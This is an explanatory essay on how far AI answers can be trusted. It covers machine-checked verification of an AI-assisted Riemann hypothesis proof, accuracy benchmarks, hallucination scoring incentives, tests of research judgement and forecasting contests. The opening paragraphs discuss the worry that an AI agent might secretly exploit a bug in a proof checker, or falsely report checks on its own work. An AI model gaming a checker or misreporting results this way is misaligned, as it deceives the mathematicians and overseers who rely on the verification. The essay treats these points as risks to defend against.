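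The kernel might also contain a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains why people who work on Lean worried about this during 2026. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel and other checkers. AI was also writing longer proofs. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might secretly exploit a bug because that was easier than proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen any agent try this unless someone asked it to, but a checker should be able to reject invalid proofs even from an AI under pressure to get a proof accepted.

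The usual defence is to run several checkers by different programmers, hoping they don't all share the same bug. Breitner wanted a checker that was proved never to accept a false theorem. In July, with Claude's help, he began to build one that would justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, but this was too slow. He then created con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that set theory is free of contradictions, as nearly all of mathematics does. A program also had to check the guarantee, so some trust in software is still needed.

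Sutherland ran con-leche on the Riemann proof, and it accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (individual definitions and theorems) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Nanoda, a checker written independently in another programming language, accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes. A third program, lean4lean, accepted every module, although Sutherland had to raise its step limit for five of them. An older version of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it couldn't handle one construction in it.

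Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported version of the proof when Sutherland last updated this log, late on 20 November. By the next day it had accepted that version too. Because the export contains only data, malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with these checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records separate checks at the University of Waterloo, which also finished on 21 November with no errors.

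The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a theorem. It could be false only if every one of these checkers had wrongly accepted the same proof, or if the foundations they share were inconsistent.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. People may need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but if you tell them the numbers are 83 and 97, they only have to multiply. They don't need to know who found the factors or how, or whether that person is usually honest. For numbers with hundreds of digits, finding the factors can take a huge amount of computing, but a computer can still multiply the factors in an instant.

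The Riemann proof is an answer of this kind. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years, and Alpöge and Claude worked on theirs for months, but con-leche checked it in minutes. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a formally verified proof as one whose "correctness no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author". This applies to an AI author too, so the theorem would be just as secure even if Claude were wrong about most things or tried to deceive people.

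Belief in the theorem therefore rests on the checkers and the people who vetted the formal statement, not on Claude's authority. If Claude had only replied "true", mathematicians would have learned almost nothing, because most of them already thought the hypothesis was true and they couldn't have tested the reply. Turing's imaginary oracle gives only verdicts of that sort, and people can believe it only because he stipulated that it never errs. Claude needed no such guarantee because it supplied a proof with its verdict.

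Most people cannot read Lean and will not download a file that unpacks to more than 60 gigabytes, so they have to defer to Sutherland, Rubinstein and the Lean community. This is much safer than deferring to Claude, because these people work at different institutions and published what they did. Anyone who doubts them can repeat the main checks on a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but it only helped to run the checkers, which are separate programs. It would be a serious problem for the checks' independence if Claude had reported the results on its own answer and nobody had looked further. However, dozens of people compiled the code and got an identical export, so a false report would probably have come to light within hours.

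People drew very different lessons about AI from the proof. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and fears that this includes improving AI itself. Williams suggests that the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

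These two views are compatible. Both leave open how reliable AI is where no quick and decisive check exists, as with scientific questions that need experiments and most matters of judgement. The Riemann proof shows that Claude can produce extremely valuable ideas in mathematics, which makes its proposals worth examining but is a poor reason to believe them without checking.

### Proof without understanding

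A few days after the announcement, Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Mathematicians already understood why Fermat's Last Theorem was true when it was formally proved. Buzzard explained in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's model followed a 1995 account of a proof they had already found. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to start looking for the explanation after the proof had been checked by machine.

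Some benefits of the proof don't depend on an explanation. Hundreds of papers and books work out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and those consequences are now established too. But mathematicians wanted more from a proof than certainty that the hypothesis is true. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The Lean code may well contain such ideas, but people have to find them before they can use them elsewhere.

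The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and question whether the AI's result is a proof in the full sense. Mathematical proofs, they argue, have historically contained ideas that one expert can grasp and pass on to another, and have given people reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's testimony. Mathematicians rely on colleagues in practice, but in principle they could always check the argument themselves. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that many people regard formal proofs as the ideal for this reason. They think the large number of AI-generated proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

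Part of this disagreement is about what to call the Lean code, which establishes that the hypothesis is true whatever its name. The point about testimony is more interesting, because running a checker falls somewhere between working through an argument and taking someone's word. A person who runs con-leche relies on an instrument, as people rely on a calculator, and gets strong evidence that the theorem is true without any insight into why.

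Mathematicians also relied heavily on one another before AI. The original classification of finite simple groups runs to well over 10,000 journal pages, more than almost anyone will read. But each part had a human author who could answer questions about it, whereas nobody could do that for the whole Riemann proof when Alpöge released his code.

An intelligible proof can also be wrong. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a rival 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the manuscript. Within about eight hours, other readers had used AI models to find problems in it, and Vakil added a note to say so. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents then translated the draft into Lean, found 293 statements that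 were false as printed, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so it assumed what it set out to prove. The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo, since the draft was unfinished and Vakil had meant to post it a year later, but the flaw still stayed hidden longer in prose that experts could read than in the Lean version.

### Responsibility and corporate power

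The Association for Human Mathematics objected on the day of the announcement, before the Lean community had finished its work. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) said that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or to be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct. The association accused AI companies of promoting research that excuses people from responsibility and hands their work to machines the companies control. It called for democratic oversight of those companies, which it said were using milestones like this one to publicize the superintelligence they want to build.

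The complaint about certainty became much weaker a day later, when the checks were complete. Nobody can offer full certainty about a long human proof either, and few human proofs have gone through so many independent checks. Named people did take responsibility for the claim that the proof is correct, and their reputations would suffer if it were not. But nobody could yet take responsibility for an account of the ideas, such as which are new and which come from earlier mathematicians.

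The objection about power would stand even if the proof were perfect. The leading models belong to companies, which decide who may use them and on what terms. Torres reports that Alpöge described the timing of his announcement as "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. Lean is open source, so anyone can use and inspect it, and mathematicians can check a company's results without its permission. They may still depend on the company to find new results.

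Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already criticised the companies' aims in a September 2026 declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems. But they said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

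### How mathematicians digest a proof

Tao had explained in August why counting solved problems used to be a fair proxy for progress in general. When people solved a hard problem, they usually developed a new technique, which other researchers took up and students learned, and someone wrote a textbook. AI can produce the solution without the rest. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He also quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who held that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

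Tao divides the solution of a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. He calls the last stage canonicalization and considers it the most valuable, because it gives a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Three months before Alpöge's announcement, Tao warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. The Riemann proof went through the first two stages almost at once but had barely begun the other three.

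Tao expects unexplained proofs to pile up, because AI speeds up the early stages more than the late ones. A related worry is about the libraries that proof checking depends on. Some enthusiasts want AI to formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support the general aim but warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. Careful work mattered for the Riemann hypothesis, where people could trust the formal statement only because humans had slowly written and vetted it beforehand.

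Explaining the Riemann proof has gone faster than one might have expected. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It has a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein's team checked the compact edition the next day, and all six checkers accepted it. Others have made an interactive map of the argument and a 73-page account that specifies which steps it takes on trust.

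The longest explanation so far is Rubinstein's own guide, a 265-page working draft that he wrote with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two other estimates. The guide reduces the inequality to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them outright. A reader can follow the outline of the argument but has to rely on the Lean code for its central part.

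Tao gives two reasons for caution about explanations written with AI's help. Current systems often explain trivial steps at length and interesting ones only briefly. They can also write too smoothly. Human authors tend to slow down at difficult points, perhaps with an apology or an unusually careful argument, which shows readers where to concentrate.

An explanation may also fail to match the proof that the computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the Lean proof that came with it. Alpöge avoided this problem at first by releasing no written proof, but any guide to his code could have it. Lean can confirm that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis, but not that an English explanation describes the code correctly, so readers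 have to judge that themselves or trust whoever wrote it.

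## Tests of general knowledge and judgement

Lean could confirm the Riemann proof because the code spelled out every step. Most questions people ask an AI don't have answers that can be checked this way, so anyone deciding whether to believe the system has to go by how often it has been right on similar questions. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Almost nobody can answer most of the questions in one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, while most people can answer those in another, Humanity's First Exam, usually in about a minute.

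### Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models already scored above 90% on popular benchmarks when researchers began work on a harder one. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI therefore offered $500,000 in prizes for questions that required graduate-level expertise. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The benchmark has 2,500 questions on over 100 subjects. Their topics include ancient inscriptions from Palmyra and the microscopic anatomy of birds, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

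When the exam came out in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The other three models with scores in the same comparison got between 57.2% and 67.7%. Probably no human could match any of these results, because an expert on Palmyra is unlikely to know much about the anatomy of birds. On most academic questions outside your field, a model like this is in a substantially better position than you are, as Jäger's definition of an authority requires.

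The rise from 8% exaggerates the progress somewhat. The organisers removed any question that an AI answered correctly during testing, so the first models were bound to do badly. Tools also raise scores. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, reports 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when the model could search the web and run code. The testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam and looked for signs that the model had found the answers there.

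Claude Fable 5.2 still got about one question in four wrong, and the score does not show which ones. In a passage quoted by the University of Sydney (2026), the exam's creators say a high score would show expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions". Such questions have a single answer that someone already knows, unlike many of the questions people would most like to ask an oracle.

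### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 a team at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which instead tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Other questions have no picture and involve tasks such as sorting a list or following a simple rule for rearranging symbols.

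The researchers started from embarrassing AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a wrong answer would look absurd. They then wrote variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and kept only the variants that at least one model got wrong.

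Four people tried each original question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers dropped questions that fewer than three of the four solved, then removed many more because of ambiguities and other faults. This left 136 families, each with one original question and three variants. People answered the remaining original questions correctly 90.8% of the time.

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the lead at 97.8%. Even on easy questions, small error rates add up for people who ask a model many things. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent of one another, its chance of getting five answers in a row right is 0.97⁵, or about 86%.

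Kelly and colleagues set a stricter standard. A model passes a family of four questions only if it answers every question correctly on all four tries. They ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four runs picked at random from the six would all be correct. A family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. If one of a question's six runs was wrong, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs avoid it, so a single error in the family's 24 runs cuts its score from 1 to one third.

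By this measure the top five models averaged 85.8%, which is close to the figure for five independent tries only by coincidence. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The models did much better because each tends to fail the same few questions repeatedly.

### Repeating a question and asking another model

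This clustering makes asking again a poor way to check an AI's answer when you don't know the right one. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and the figure rose only to 97.9% when Kelly and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of four tries succeeded. So when it got a question wrong once, it nearly always got it wrong on all four tries. A user who repeated such a question would usually get another wrong answer and might take the repetition as confirmation.

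Asking a question again helps more with weaker models. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, was right on 74.8% of single tries and got 85.4% of questions right at least once in four tries. Its answers often varied between tries, so an attentive user would have reason to doubt them.

Trying the model on a very similar question doesn't help much either. For each of the top 12 models, in most of the four-question families where it made any mistake, it failed just one question and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. A model can therefore fail a question even if it reliably answers others that look much the same to a person.

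A second opinion from another company's model is also worth less than it seems, because models that agree may share a blind spot. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 of 324 runs for the other three questions.

### Where the errors fell

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Many counts were off by one, and models repeatedly made mistakes with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Claude Fable 5.2, which assigned these causes, was also one of the models tested, but Gemini 4 Carbon,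 a Google model, repeated the work and chose the same cause 84% of the time.

Giving a model more time to reason helped far more with symbols than with pictures. On mathematical and rule-following families, Gemini 4 Carbon's score by the strict measure rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. On vision, its score rose from 66.8% to 69.9%. More reasoning can catch a slip in a calculation, but it helps little if the model has misread the picture.

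People did worst on mathematical questions and best on questions about pictures, the opposite of the models' pattern. Their mistakes usually came from carelessness. Three of the four people asked about an event that never happened named a real treaty. Because models fail on questions that people rarely get wrong, how easy a question seems to a user is a poor guide to whether an AI's answer needs checking.

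The exam doesn't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use, since the researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable, because nobody asked the human volunteers to answer 16 times without an error, and at 90.8% per try many of them would surely have failed. The best models could still be authorities, in Jäger's sense, on many of these tasks, but they are not infallible, even on questions that a child could answer.

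### Why models answer when they do not know

In Humanity's First Exam, models declined to give any definite answer in only 4% of the runs they got wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Such hedging would help a reader only if the models hedged less when they were right, and Kelly and colleagues didn't examine the correct answers.

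A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper for OpenAI, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and two colleagues attributed part of the problem to facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If the birthday appears only once in the training text, the model will probably not retain it, but it can still produce a date that looks right.

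The model could answer "I don't know" in such cases, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it, as in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for errors. Developers who want a high place on a leaderboard therefore have a reason to train models that always answer.

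Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses three points. Then answering earns, on average:

*p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3*

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one guesses, it will get about 70 right and 30 wrong. If the other abstains, it will get 60 right and none wrong. The guesser has the higher accuracy, but with the penalty it scores about −20 and the other model scores 60.

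OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors. If each error had lost three points, both models would have scored below zero, and a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

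Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decide whether to answer. The right penalty depends on the stakes, since a wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm but a wrong drug dose could kill someone. The method also requires calibration, because a model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer when it shouldn't.

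The company Artificial Analysis uses a milder penalty in its AA-Omniscience test, which has 6,000 questions. A wrong answer loses one point, so answering improves a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best of them scored 4.8 on a scale that runs to 100. Those models are now several generations old.

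Published hallucination rates have fallen since then, but they are less reliable than they look. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The early copies gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from later that afternoon gave 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. Astra does much better than Sol in both versions, but the revision changed its rate from about one answer in 24 to one in 50, a difference that matters to users. Any such rate also applies only to the kind of questions the company tested.

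A case from November 2026 shows how a fluent answer can hide a gap in knowledge. In *Modern LLMs Don't Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, N8 Programs (2026) asked leading models, without web search, whether Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think the welfare of current AI models matters for its own sake. Gemini 4 Carbon replied, with no hint of doubt, that they do not, and that in their view people have "zero moral obligation" to worry about it. GPT-6 Astra gave a similar account of Yudkowsky but said it was less confident about Soares and would not attribute a denial to him. Claude Fable 5.2 answered that neither man claims to know. N8 Programs considers the common answer wrong.

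### Judging research proposals

All of these tests rely on known right answers, but people often want a wise adviser to judge things nobody can look up, such as which of two projects is more worthwhile. Researchers call this ability "taste". *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested it on AI safety research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that a human researcher preferred.

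The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. Guessing would give 50%, and Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it only narrowly beat chance. No other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

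Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes another strong model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he says most of the feedback he has seen was also negative.

The meaning of the experts' labels is less clear. When the researchers first scored the proposals independently, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by using only scores that a researcher gave after discussion and with strong confidence, and to 77% by also requiring a gap of at least two points between the proposals. The test therefore contains the cases on which experts were most likely to agree, and each "right answer" is the preference of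 one confident person. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The recorded discussions help to explain why the experts differed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct these mistakes. In 23% of cases they had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. Doing the research could settle those disagreements. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and there may be no fact that would settle that.

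A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The commenter thought neither the experts nor Fable 5 had the resources to form a considered opinion.

So a low score doesn't prove that a model has poor judgement. A model with better judgement than the experts would sometimes disagree with them, and the test would mark it wrong each time. But some of the models' failures would be faults even if the experts were wrong. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability that models gave to their choice by up to 25 percentage points. The models also favoured proposals that closely answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose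 proposals came from different questions. Given its overall score, this implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18.

A test could avoid relying on expert opinion by waiting to see which research succeeds. *TastyBench*, an earlier test by Parv Mahajan and two colleagues, asked models to predict how fast papers would collect citations. The models did badly at this too, but the test's creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research, since they partly reflect fashion. Nobody yet has a way to check such judgements as reliably as the Lean kernel checks proofs.

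### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see such results as part of a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks where success is easy to verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly. Their own evidence comes from a project that asks AI agents to carry out open-ended research and write it up. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

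Models would plausibly do better on problems that a program can mark than on those that need an expert's judgement. When a program can mark the answers, a company can train a model on a huge number of problems and reward every success. This is more expensive when each answer takes ten minutes of an expert's time and a second expert might disagree.

AI safety research allows a fairly direct comparison, because it includes both kinds of task. In August 2026, the same month TASTE came out, researchers at Anthropic reported on AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in models. Benchmarks measured each fault, so the agents could try a method and see whether it worked. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with human ideas made no difference. AI thus did better than experts when it could measure the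 result, but worse when it had to judge a proposal by reading it. The tasks also differ in that the agents could learn from failed attempts, while the models in TASTE could not.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour inside the company. Its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. This is weaker evidence, because a company may leave such decisions to people for reasons other than the quality of the AI's judgement.

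These results are better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. Showing growth would require measuring both kinds of task repeatedly on comparable scales. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 74.2% in less than two years, while models released between October 2025 and August 2026 mostly stayed near chance on TASTE, which fits the claim that the gap is growing. But 92 pairs are too few to reveal modest progress, and Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason.

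However, the Allen Institute for AI's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026), which tests models on scientific work, found that skill at coding, reading papers and analysing data did not guarantee sound research from start to finish. Kapoor and colleagues would expect this result. But recent gains were largest in the hardest workflows, so models may be catching up there.

Humanity's First Exam also only partly fits the pattern. Anyone can verify how many mugs in a picture have no steam above them, and companies could train models on millions of such pictures. The best models still made most of their mistakes on questions of this kind. A task that is easy to verify is easier to train for, but users can't assume that a model will be reliable on it.

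## Forecasting contests and the limits of prediction

People can check a forecast only after the event, so forecasting falls between tasks that are easy to verify and tasks that are open-ended. Prediction is also the oldest job of an oracle, and researchers can now measure how well people and AI systems do it.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began measuring the accuracy of forecasts. In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about the most basic facts of the cold war. He collected predictions that could be checked against later events, and reported in 2005 that the specialists had barely done better than chance. He later found a small group of people who did much better and called them superforecasters.

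Like Croesus's test of the oracles, a forecasting contest uses questions whose answers the source can't look up. The answers to an ordinary benchmark may appear in a model's training text, but next quarter's car sales can't, because they haven't happened yet.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast that people can score specifies an event, a date and a probability, unlike Delphi's prophecy to Croesus. Metaculus, a website that runs contests between human and AI forecasters, uses a logarithmic score, which depends on the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened.

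Suppose Anna gives an event a 70% chance and Carl gives it 90%. If it doesn't happen, what counts is the 30% and the 10% they gave to that outcome. Multiplied by 100, their scores are:

| | Anna (70%) | Carl (90%) | Carl's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The event happens | 100 × ln 0.7 = −35.7 | 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5 | 25.1 |
| It does not happen | 100 × ln 0.3 = −120.4 | 100 × ln 0.1 = −230.3 | −109.9 |

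Carl gains 25 points on Anna when he is right and loses 110 when he is wrong, so his extra confidence helps him only if such events happen more than about 81% of the time. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they really believe; exaggeration and excessive caution both lower it. Anyone who gives an event a 100% chance scores minus infinity if it fails to happen, so a single mistake would give an oracle that always spoke with certainty the worst possible score.

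To compare two forecasters, Metaculus calculates 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. The last column of the table shows this score. Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes much of the effect of how hard the questions are.

### People against AI systems in 2026

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) notes that an AI had never won before. A few weeks earlier, de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) counted five AI systems in the top ten, with people in second and third place. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but he compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI has caught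 up.

Ranks in the Cup can mislead because many entrants answer only some of the questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own AI systems came 33rd in the spring Cup. This put it in the top 3% of 1,130 entrants, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions.

Metaculus also runs a stricter contest called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI systems answer the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. A forecaster who gave 70.2% to everything that happened would have the same lead over one who gave 70%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten, so the result is a statistical tie.

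In the three rounds before spring 2025, the professionals led the bots by between 9 and 18 points, with no clear sign that the bots were improving. In spring 2025 the lead was 20 points, which is like giving a 70% probability to everything that happened when your rival gave 57%. In spring 2026 it fell suddenly to 1.25 points.

*FutureEval Spring Results* reports that Metaculus released 327 questions for its spring 2026 round between January and April, one every two hours, on politics, business, science, sport and other subjects. One asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May (it was). The professionals got a random sample of 100 of these, of which 99 counted.

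Metaculus picked the professionals for their past accuracy and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the human forecasts. To choose the bot team, Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the professionals hadn't answered and took the top ten. Ranking them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky on those questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

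The professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions in that round, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. Bots seemed to do better than people on questions with numeric answers and worse on the others, though the samples were small.

People still have an advantage as individuals. In the summer round, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. All 274 summer bots together trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so the team's result depends on first identifying the good systems.

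A tie also doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. In the spring round, the plausible values ranged from a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 for the bots.

### ForecastBench and its critics

A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

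ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about how a published series of numbers will change. They suit a machine that can quickly look up thousands of past values. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are often about events with no close precedent. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the typical superforecaster on market questions as well.

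The comparison has a serious weakness, which the Institute acknowledges. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering newer questions. The Institute adjusts statistically for differences in question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts get older.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out another problem with the market questions. Forecasters receive the current market price with each question, so a system can do well by repeating it. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A good score on these questions may therefore mostly reflect what market traders already know.

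Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the dispute, makes a similar objection in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI tied to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, whereas superforecasters ignored a burst of news about American interest rates and were right. It also says that Metaculus's professionals had beaten the AI systems "by a large margin" in every contest, but this no longer holds after the two FutureEval rounds of 2026.

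FutureEval is better evidence because both teams answered the same questions at almost the same time. It suggests the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months.

Most leading models were close to chance at judging research proposals in TASTE. De Neufville used to think that AI's poor judgement would hold it back in forecasting too. He now thinks judgement matters less than he had assumed, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take them too long, and AI can do that analysis. He says AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. Such systems still make mistakes with probabilities, are overconfident in their reasoning and fail to open some web pages.

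### How far the best forecasts are from certainty

ForecastBench also converts accuracy into an index. Harford explains that an infallible oracle that gave every event a probability of 0% or 100% would score 100, and someone who always said 50% would score 50. In October 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning scored a little over 61.

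You would also score 68.9 if you gave a 68.9% chance to each event on a long list and they all happened. By this measure, the best forecasters are closer to a coin-flipper than to an infallible oracle.

On these figures, the best AI system could count as an authority, in Jäger's sense, for most people, because it forecasts substantially better than they do. It wouldn't be one for a superforecaster. Its published record also gives you better grounds for trust than visitors to Delphi had, at least on questions similar to those in the record. But the record only supports trusting the probabilities the system gives. If you treat a well-calibrated 70% as a yes, you will be wrong about three times in ten.

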